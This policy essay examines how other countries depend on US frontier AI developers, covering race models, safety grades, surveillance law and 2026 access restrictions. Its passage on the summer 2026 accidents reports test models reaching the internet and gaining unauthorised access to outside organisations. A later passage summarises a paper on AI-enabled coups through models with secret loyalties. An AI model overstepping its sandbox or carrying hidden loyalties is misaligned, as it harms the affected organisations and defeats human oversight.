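An American lead over China is a lead for several companies that compete with one another. With three American firms and one Chinese developer in the race, the formulas give a 61% risk of disaster, assuming maximum enmity and that all four know one another's capabilities. The assumption of known capabilities is probably the closest to a world of public tests and leaderboards. If the Chinese developer drops out, the risk falls to 53%. If the three American firms merge and the Chinese developer stays in, it falls to 42%, and probably further, since the merged firm should be more capable than any of the three. By this measure, merging the American firms would improve safety more than beating China would, but it would also leave customers abroad with a single American supplier.

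The size of the lead over China may not matter. Suppose Anthropic is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.8 ahead of Moonshot. The pressure on Anthropic then comes from OpenAI, so doubling the lead over Moonshot would not change Anthropic's safety level. A supporter of American dominance could plausibly reply that American firms mind losing to each other much less than losing to China. A small extension of the model can allow for this. If enmity between the American firms is only 0.2, Anthropic's safety level rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but OpenAI still limits it. Moonshot would have to come within 0.5 of Anthropic to matter more.

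If all the leading teams are in one country, its government can bind them by law without negotiating a treaty, an advantage the model leaves out. The order of June 2026 showed how quickly Washington can act when it wants to. But people who most want their country to win often oppose rules that would slow it down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which rejects racing even on grounds of national self-interest, lists avoiding such rules and slowing down competitors as the two priorities of the view it criticises.

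*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. Most real accidents are smaller, and a firm that causes one may lose customers or face lawsuits, so it has more reason to be careful than the model assumes. These pressures protect foreign victims less well. A hospital in Kenya, for example, may have no contract with the developer whose AI system disrupted it, and no practical way to sue.

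*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which rivals share the risk of a catastrophe. It finds that if coming second is bad enough, they go ahead however large the catastrophe would be. A cautious team gains little by holding back if a less cautious one can cause the same catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

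### Has the American lead bought any caution?

American developers have said they would slow down under the right conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind supported a pause. All wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify, and none committed to acting first.

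By December, leading developers were talking more openly about slowing down, according to *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had on its own delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to give the company time to improve its security and its work on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

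If the American lead over China is four to nine months, Anthropic's six-week delay uses up roughly a sixth to a third of it. So a lead can leave room for some caution, as supporters of American dominance say it should. But the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and the delay does not bind any other company. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could easily be several times too high or too low, but even a postponement ten times as long would be less than a month. The estimate also leaves out other benefits of the delay, such as the added security for other countries if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal.

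### The accidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed an accident in which models it was testing reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic also said that its model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and in August Meta reported that its AI had hacked another company. OpenAI's staff had deliberately reduced the safeguards on the models they were testing. Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the models had "gone rogue", because the testers had asked them to find complicated routes through a computer system and had not reliably enforced any boundary.

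On this reading, the remedy is to isolate test systems better, which is fairly ordinary work and need not slow a developer's research much. But three of the richest technology companies in the world failed to isolate theirs well enough within a few months. Their lead over China had not made them careful enough. Chinese developers may have had similar accidents without disclosing them, so a lack of reports from China is weak evidence that its developers are safer.

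The European Union's response shows what a large group of dependent countries can do after an accident. The European Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later it gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and on 1 September it announced information requests to dozens of companies, The Star reports in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It also asked developers whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

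Formal investigations could follow in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU, so it evidently still lacked a full answer months after the event. Its case may still fail, because the AI Act exempts research and both accidents happened during testing. The EU can demand answers because its market is too valuable for the companies to abandon lightly. A country with a small market, such as Nepal, lacks that leverage and would have to rely on news reports.

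### Are American developers safer than Chinese ones?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published grades for nine AI developers. Seven experts judged them on 37 indicators, such as whether they test for dangerous abilities and whether employees can safely report problems. Grades run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The last column shows the grades for plans to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing a comparable catastrophe.

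| Developer | Country | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 (C+) | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 (C) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in Britain) | 2.01 (C) | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 (D+) | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D−) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D−) | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 (F) | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F |
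| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F |

The five American-owned developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, so the American group is clearly ahead on published practices. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the two national averages, so it matters a good deal to a dependent country which American company leads. Mistral came last, which matters to any country hoping for an allied frontier developer, because Mistral is the closest to being one.

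These grades are at best a rough guide. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and much of its evidence comes from what companies publish or tell it, which favours firms that write long safety documents. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework (a document setting out which dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond if it finds them). The institute attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own efforts. A firm that follows strict state rules could be safer than it looks on such an index, though outsiders would find this hard to check. The index does not cover Moonshot, which makes the leading Chinese model, and its evidence ends on 3 June, before the summer's accidents.

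The trend is less favourable to the American companies than their scores are. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The race model predicts this behaviour, and the competitors include other American firms.

### Few holders, or a single point of failure

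Having one leading country could also keep the most dangerous models in fewer hands. If each organisation with such a model had a 2% chance a year of letting the weights leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 6% with three holders and about 18% with ten. Nobody can recall a leaked copy, so the number of holders matters a lot for misuse. Publishing the weights removes this protection altogether.

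When only a few developers have the most capable models, they can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did in April 2026 by limiting the release of its bug-finding model. The head start lasts until other developers catch up, which takes only months for hacking skills. A ministry in Nepal with an old server that nobody updates doesn't benefit from the head start and is exposed when it ends.

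With a single leading country, however, everyone depends on a few organisations not making mistakes, and powerful American institutions have made them before. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret to use it for spying. Somebody obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used the tool in WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many hospitals had not installed it.

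Concentration also makes customers more likely to fail at the same time. If banks, ministries and power companies in fifty countries all use the same three models, a hidden flaw in one of them, or a government order like the one in June, can affect a large share of these organisations on the same day. With many suppliers, such failures would be smaller and more spread out, but more organisations could leak a dangerous model. Having few suppliers therefore seems better for preventing deliberate misuse, while having several seems better for keeping essential services running. A country can get part of both benefits by keeping a less capable model from another supplier ready as a backup.

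### Could a large lead provoke an attack?

A lead big enough to let American developers relax might also frighten China into attacking. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state seemed close to building AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the AI. They would therefore try to sabotage the project, covertly at first and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and predicts that the threat of sabotage will discourage any state from trying to dominate the others.

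The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why a state may attack a rival that is growing stronger even though both would do better under a peaceful deal. Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year. If the weaker one fights now, it can expect 40 a year afterwards. If it waits a year, the stronger one will be so far ahead that the weaker can hold on to only 20 a year. Over ten years, the weaker state gets 400 by fighting now and at most 280 by waiting, even if the stronger state gives it the whole 100 in the first year. An equal split would give each of them 500, but the stronger state cannot convincingly promise to keep sharing equally once nobody can force it to.

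This suggests that the risk of attack is highest when the gap is widening and the follower can still do something about it, rather than rising steadily with the size of the lead. The follower loses little by waiting while the lead is small and steady, and an attack would probably fail once the leader is far ahead and well defended. An American lead that grew from a few months to the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for might have to pass through this period of high risk.

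In a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025) doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, while a dangerous AI project may look much like ordinary commercial research. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the United States and China cannot see each other's progress well enough, so a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Deterrence requires rivals to know more about each other, but in the race model they are safer knowing less.

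China seems unlikely to fire missiles at data centres in Virginia, since the United States could respond with nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage seems much more plausible, partly because the victim might not be able to prove who did it. Data centres that American firms run abroad could be more tempting targets, because attacking them might carry less risk of a direct war with the United States. Countries that host these data centres therefore take on some of the risk of attack.

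Treaty allies would be the most exposed in an open conflict. Japan hosts American bases close to Taiwan and could hardly stay out of a war there. India or Indonesia might stay neutral and still lose their supply of Taiwanese chips. A poor country that imports its food and fuel would face higher prices, as many did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. For an adversary such as Iran, the more immediate danger is that better AI makes it easier for the United States to attack, because starting another air campaign takes less effort when a small staff can choose the targets.

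## What power does dependence give the US government and the firms?

The US government can hurt another country, without attacking it, by stopping a service the country relies on. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, explained how this kind of power arises. Economists mostly ignored the book when it appeared, according to the economic historian Eichengreen, but its ideas have come back into use.

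Hirschman studied Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Both countries gained from the trade, but Germany could have replaced its partner far more easily than Bulgaria could. German diplomats could therefore ask Bulgaria for favours without mentioning trade. Hirschman called this the "influence effect". It is stronger when the weaker partner gains more, when adjusting to losing the trade would take longer and be more painful, and when the businesses that profit from it press their own government harder to protect it.

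A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works for AI. Suppose American models add 2% to a country's yearly income, and Chinese open-weight models would provide three-quarters of that benefit. If switching takes three months, during which the country has neither, a one-year cutoff costs about 0.9% of a year's income. If the country has already tested the Chinese models and can switch in a week, the cost falls to about 0.5%. But if American models improve so much that the Chinese ones provide only a quarter of the benefit, the cost rises to 1.5%, even with a one-week switch. In this example, the gap between the best and second-best supplier matters more than preparation.

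If the United States cut off a country's access, it would lose only some sales, a small loss unless the customer was as large as the European Union. Dependence also gives businesses a reason to lobby their own governments to avoid conflict with the United States, as Hirschman argued about trade. A Kenyan bank that has built its fraud checks on an American model, for example, has a reason to lobby against a digital tax that might annoy the US government, even if no US official has threatened anything.

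A poor country such as Nepal has probably gained less from AI so far, so a cutoff would do it less harm, but it also has fewer engineers who could manage a switch to alternatives. Iran is already shut out, so the US government has nothing left to withhold from it.

### Denial and monitoring

Hirschman looked mainly at trade between pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at networks instead. They argue that global networks tend to develop a few hubs, because newcomers join where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect, or collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. (The Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everyone.)

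One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks built it in the 1970s because they feared depending on a system owned by one New York bank. It connected about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in 2016. The US government was later able to use SWIFT for its own purposes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under a European law that Washington had pushed for.

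To use a hub in this way, a state needs legal or physical control over it and domestic laws that let officials act. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could monitor the internet but had no institutions for cutting other states off from it. It can do both with AI. The leading developers are American companies with most of their computers in the United States. Officials used export-control law to deny access in June 2026, and surveillance law lets them monitor use.

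A ministry can change its AI model without anyone else changing theirs, whereas a bank cannot easily leave SWIFT on its own, because the system is useful only if other banks are on it. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud services behind them, not a network. The US government's power to deny access to AI is therefore probably weaker than its power over payments, as long as a good second supplier exists.

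Cutting a country off can also make it easier or harder to monitor. In August 1914 Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables, forcing German messages onto routes that Britain could read or block, as the blogger aashishreddy describes. In 1917 British codebreakers intercepted one of these messages, the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. A country that lost access to American AI would more likely switch to Chinese open-weight models run on its own machines, where American agencies would find it harder to see what its officials typed. This gives Washington a reason to keep foreign customers connected.

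### What can US authorities order a company to hand over?

AI companies may receive more revealing information than email providers do. For example, a trade ministry might paste its whole negotiating position into a model and ask where the position is weakest. Two US laws determine much of what happens to such data.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 is mainly a tool for criminal investigators. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin. Under the act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. To read the content of messages, investigators generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the messages contain evidence of a crime. The provider can challenge the order. The act is therefore better suited to investigating a particular person, for instance over bribery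 or sanctions evasion, than to mass surveillance.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is for spying, and it works differently:

1. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send a special court the rules they will follow.
2. The court reviews the rules but does not approve individual targets.
3. The intelligence agencies choose targets, who must be non-Americans believed to be outside the United States, and must expect to obtain foreign intelligence from them.
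4. The agencies direct American communications and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications, and the companies must keep this secret.

A target does not have to be suspected of a crime. Foreign intelligence includes information relevant to American foreign policy, so a trade official could be a target. American officials estimate that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), up from about 292,000 in 2024. That is roughly one for every 23,000 people outside the United States. A student abroad who asks a chatbot about algebra is very unlikely to be a target, but foreign ministry staff have much more reason to worry.

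No published order confirms that the agencies have used section 702 on an AI company. But the law covers companies that offer computing or storage to the public, so it almost certainly covers online AI services. Collection starts from a target's email address or phone number, and an AI account is usually linked to one.

Congress let section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued because the court had approved a year of it in March. Companies must still obey existing orders, and the court can hold them in contempt if they don't, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The approval runs until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senior members of both parties want to renew the law before then. The government claims that over three-fifths of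 the president's daily briefing draws on such collection (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*), so a permanent end seems unlikely.

If Congress did not renew it, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. This would protect a Kenyan journalist much better than a Kenyan ministry, because a foreign government is a foreign power by definition. The main reform under debate would require a warrant to search the collected data only when agencies were looking for Americans' communications.

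People in some allied countries have slightly more protection. Under an executive order from 2022, residents of the European Union and Britain can complain to a special review body about American surveillance, but Indians and Nepalis cannot. A president can revoke the order at any time.

Leaving American suppliers would make American spying slower and riskier but would not end it, since the National Security Agency can also intercept cables or break into foreign computers. A Chinese online service would be no safer. Chatham House notes that China requires companies storing data within its jurisdiction to give the state access.

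### What does local hosting prevent?

Many governments ask American companies to keep data inside the country. Local inspectors can then visit the data centre, local courts can issue orders to its staff, and the data stays available if an undersea cable breaks. This gives much less protection against American legal orders, because those apply to the company wherever its computers are. A Canadian government white paper warned of this in November 2025, according to Chatham House. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to US authorities without France's agreement, though he said this had never happened.

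The table below compares four ways of using a model.

| Arrangement | Can a US order to a company obtain the data? | Can a US order stop the service? |
|---|---|---|
| American model in the United States | Yes | Yes |
| American model in an American company's local data centre | Yes, if the company can reach the data | Yes |
| American model on a local operator's machines | Only what the operator or its American supplier can be made to provide | Probably, by ending the licence, updates and support |
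| Open-weight model on the country's own machines | No, if no American company is involved | No, though it could block new chips |

Encryption helps less with AI than with messaging. The provider of an end-to-end encrypted messaging app cannot read its users' messages, so it cannot hand them over. A language model has to work on readable text, so the provider's machines must decrypt each request. A customer can ask the company to delete requests as soon as it has answered them, but an order under section 702 can also require the company to pass on future requests as they arrive. Some newer chips protect data better by decrypting it only inside a sealed area that the data centre's operator cannot look into, but the customer then has to trust the chip's designer, which is usually American as well.

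### What conditions can Washington attach?

Access does not have to be all or nothing. A supplier's government can also set terms. The United Arab Emirates, a wealthy country with cheap energy, accepted some demanding ones in exchange for chips and a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Commerce Department and news reports described the main terms in May 2025:

- The UAE would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.
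- It would bring its national security rules closer to American ones and prevent American technology from reaching others without permission.
- American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region.
- Under a preliminary plan that Reuters reported, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies.

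G42 agreed to remove equipment from China's Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, which helped make possible Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

Chatham House describes the deal as the UAE taking advantage of competition between the United States and China. That seems fair, since the UAE got hardware that most countries cannot buy in such quantities. In exchange, it gave up much of its ability to use that competition again later. The United States also approves the chips in batches, so it can reconsider the terms each time the UAE wants more.

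Few countries could offer as much. India can bargain with access to its large market, but Nepal would probably have to accept a company's standard terms. If the US government wanted something from Nepal in return, it would more likely ask for a diplomatic favour than for investment in US data centres.

### Has Washington used this kind of power before?

Allies may build their own alternative to a US technology even if the United States never cuts off their access, as happened with satellite navigation. The US military built GPS and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, and accuracy improved roughly tenfold. But the United States could still deny the signal in a crisis, and in March 2002 European governments approved their own system, Galileo, over American objections.

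Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of being denied GPS was enough to make US allies as well as rivals build alternatives. Europe also built its own system, Galileo, for the industry and the jobs. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, almost 15 years after its approval. A latecomer can take that long with navigation because a satellite signal does much the same job for decades, but an AI model that arrived 15 years late would be useless.

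An American company risks prosecution if it serves someone under US sanctions, so the US government may be able to cut off a person's service without specifically ordering the company to do so. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court. Both statements can be true, since the sanctions were on Khan personally, and it remains unclear who disconnected his email. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

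Ukraine's case is the clearest example of coercion. President Trump and President Zelensky argued on television on 28 February 2025. Within a week the United States had paused weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing. Maxar, a private American satellite company, also disabled Ukraine's access to images provided through a US government programme. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States lifted the pauses the same day.

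Ukraine lost access to commercial satellite images during a political dispute with Washington, and got it back once it agreed to the ceasefire Washington wanted. It might have agreed anyway, and the pause in weapons deliveries may have mattered more than the loss of images. But an army that plans its operations with an American model could lose access to it in the same way. This should be less likely for Japan and Poland, which have defence treaties that Ukraine lacked.

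These are a few cases in 25 years, during which dozens of countries used American technology every day without trouble. A complete, deliberate cutoff of a treaty ally therefore seems unlikely in any given year. An American official is probably much more likely to hint at one during a trade dispute, and the hint may be enough to influence the ally.

### Would the firms protect their foreign customers?

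American AI companies have good commercial reasons to oppose cutoffs. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. Customers who fear losing a service will hesitate to build on it. In April 2025 Microsoft responded to such fears in Europe by promising to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services there. It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland, so that European partners could keep services running if it lost.

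Frontier developers could make a similar promise by storing their weights abroad. But weights are more valuable and more dangerous than office software, and the US government could use export controls to forbid the transfer. A promise to go to court is also worth less when the customer needs the service the same day. Anthropic responded to the order of June 2026 by first switching its models off.

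The companies can also deny access for their own reasons. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that whoever controls essential infrastructure can influence the terms of governments' access to AI. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned from China, wherever they are based. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the email of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it that India had not joined. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. India's courts could help because Microsoft has a large business there that it wants to keep. A company in a country where Microsoft has few staff or assets might have waited much longer.

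A company's own decisions sometimes protect foreigners. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a mass scale. The US government had not asked it to do so. The decision limited how a US ally could spy on people who were not Microsoft's customers. Many people would welcome it, but neither Israelis nor Palestinians had a vote on it.

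### Did Anthropic's limits protect foreigners?

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related decision against Anthropic while the case continued.

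The limit on surveillance protected people in the United States. In his public statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. In 2024, the company had made an exception to its general restrictions on surveillance so that selected American agencies could analyse foreign intelligence with Claude. Such an agency may use Claude to analyse intercepted Kenyan messages, even though a Kenyan police force may not use it to track people.

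This difference has a legal basis. The US Constitution protects Americans from unreasonable searches by their own government and gives foreigners abroad almost no such protection. Most governments treat foreigners the same way, but few can collect as much as the United States. AI also removes a practical limit on what an agency can do with what it collects. Nobody could hire enough analysts to read everything 350,000 targets write, but a model could read all of it and summarise each person's contacts and opinions.

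The limit on autonomous weapons does more to protect foreigners, because the US military would mostly use such weapons abroad. But Amodei's main objection was that current models are not reliable enough, so the company could drop the limit as they improve. The limit also did not stop American planners from using Claude to help select targets in Iran at about the same time.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. After criticism, it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon could replace one supplier with another almost at once, so a single company's refusal protects people only if its competitors also refuse. The episode also gives other firms a reason to avoid such fights. A company that loses this much for defending Americans' privacy seems unlikely to take a similar risk for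 people in Indonesia.

### Who controls the firms?

Buying shares in Anthropic would give foreigners little influence over the company, according to the documents for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes the arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds this share for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be changed.

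This structure has some advantages for other countries. A hostile investor cannot take over the company, and the trustees own no shares that would gain value from a reckless decision. Anthropic's stated mission is also to benefit humanity as a whole. But no foreign government or user helps choose the trustees, and the trustees must follow American law.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, holders of as little as $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue if the directors fail to do this. A foreign government could therefore buy the right to sue quite cheaply. It would probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in the outcome.

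Other leading developers are no more open to foreign influence. Google's two founders hold about half the votes in its parent company. A non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business. Foreign customers have more influence by threatening to leave, but that again depends on having another supplier to switch to.

### What if a few people seized the US government?

So far the US government has been subject to elections and courts, however imperfectly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how that could end in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Like Amodei, they worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. They describe three ways in which this could give a small group control:

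- Open loyalty. A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems designed to obey the head of state and nobody else.
- Secret loyalty. Someone inside a developer trains a model to serve them while appearing normal. If that model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- Exclusive access. A few people at a company or in government have much more capable AI than anyone else, and use it to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into military systems.

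The paper recommends that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, that outside experts examine models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest systems so that they can check one another.

A coup of this kind would need AI that can replace most of an army and a civil service, which is well beyond what current systems can do. The plotters would also have to overcome rivals with their own AI, and a secret loyalty in the AI would have to survive years of testing by people looking for it. These are strong reasons to think it could not happen soon, but they become weaker as AI takes over more of the work. In the test of the Maven system described earlier, 20 people did targeting work that had once taken about 2,000, so far fewer people were in a position to refuse.

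The new rulers would take over every form of power over other countries described above. They could order cutoffs and read foreign data without a court or Congress to object. Allies would be especially exposed, because software their armed forces use could contain a secret loyalty. India would face a similar danger in any ministry that relied on American models. Iran already faces American attacks, but would lose whatever restraint Congress and voters still place on them. A poor country far from any conflict might notice little at first, since its new supplier could want as little from it as the old one did.

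AI could also help a leader seize power in a dependent country. A president who wanted to replace disobedient officials with a closed model rented from an American company would need that company's cooperation, and it might refuse. With an open-weight model, the president would not need a supplier's cooperation. Dependence on a foreign company could therefore make citizens of a fragile democracy safer, even though it limits their government's freedom.

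The coup argument also gives dependent countries a reason to want several competing American developers. In the race model discussed earlier, merging the American firms reduced the risk of a disaster. But a merged developer would give a few people the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. A country that worries more about accidents might favour the merger, while one that worries more about who controls the United States should probably oppose it.

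## What happened when Washington restricted access in 2026?

Foreigners' access to the best American models became a political dispute three times in 2026. The first restriction was a company's choice, the second a binding government order, and the third an informal request.

| | April | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | New OpenAI and Anthropic models |
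| Who restricted them | Anthropic | US Commerce Department | White House |
| Legal force | None | Export-control order | None |
| Who went without | Everyone Anthropic had not selected | At first, all users everywhere | Britain's AISI |
| What changed | About 150 more organisations invited on 2 June | Fable 5 back on 1 July | Reversal reported on 11 October |

### April: a model for selected organisations

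In early April, about 50 partners, most of them American, had access to Anthropic's bug-finding model, Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. European officials then learned that the model had found flaws in systems their banks and governments used every day. According to The Next Web, no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access.

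European banks waited weeks for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In late April, sources told Reuters that they might get it within days or weeks (*Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). S&P Global found that eurozone banks still did not have it on 8 May, although JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Bank of New York Mellon did. Japan's three largest banks fared better. In May a source told Reuters that they would have access in about two weeks (*Mythos goes to Tokyo*, The Next Web). Britain was one of the few countries whose officials could evaluate the model early on.

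India was also left out of the first group. Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) reports that the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, said Indian officials had raised the matter with both the US administration and Anthropic. Both had a say in who got access. At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 organisations, citing concerns about security and compute (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Access for foreign users therefore depended on limited computing capacity as well as on trust.

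On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government, Anthropic announced a larger expansion in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) lists the 14 countries that the Financial Times named. All are wealthy except India, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

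Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A bank serving everyone in Nepal would reach less than a third as many. Prioritizing partners by the number of people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, since fixing widely used software protects Nepal too, but it leaves out the systems that only Nepal uses.

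Going without Mythos may have hurt the European banks less than their governments feared. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that checking and repairing them was now the harder job. Frank Elderson, a senior banking supervisor at the European Central Bank, told lenders that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", according to FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*.

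### June: the order to Anthropic

On 2 June President Trump also signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. The order explicitly avoided a licensing system. On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners.

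At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement applied both abroad and inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own employees, but not to foreigners with permanent residence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

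Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. But companies whose software sent requests to Fable 5 automatically had to find and redirect each of those connections, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Allied businesses and governments had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

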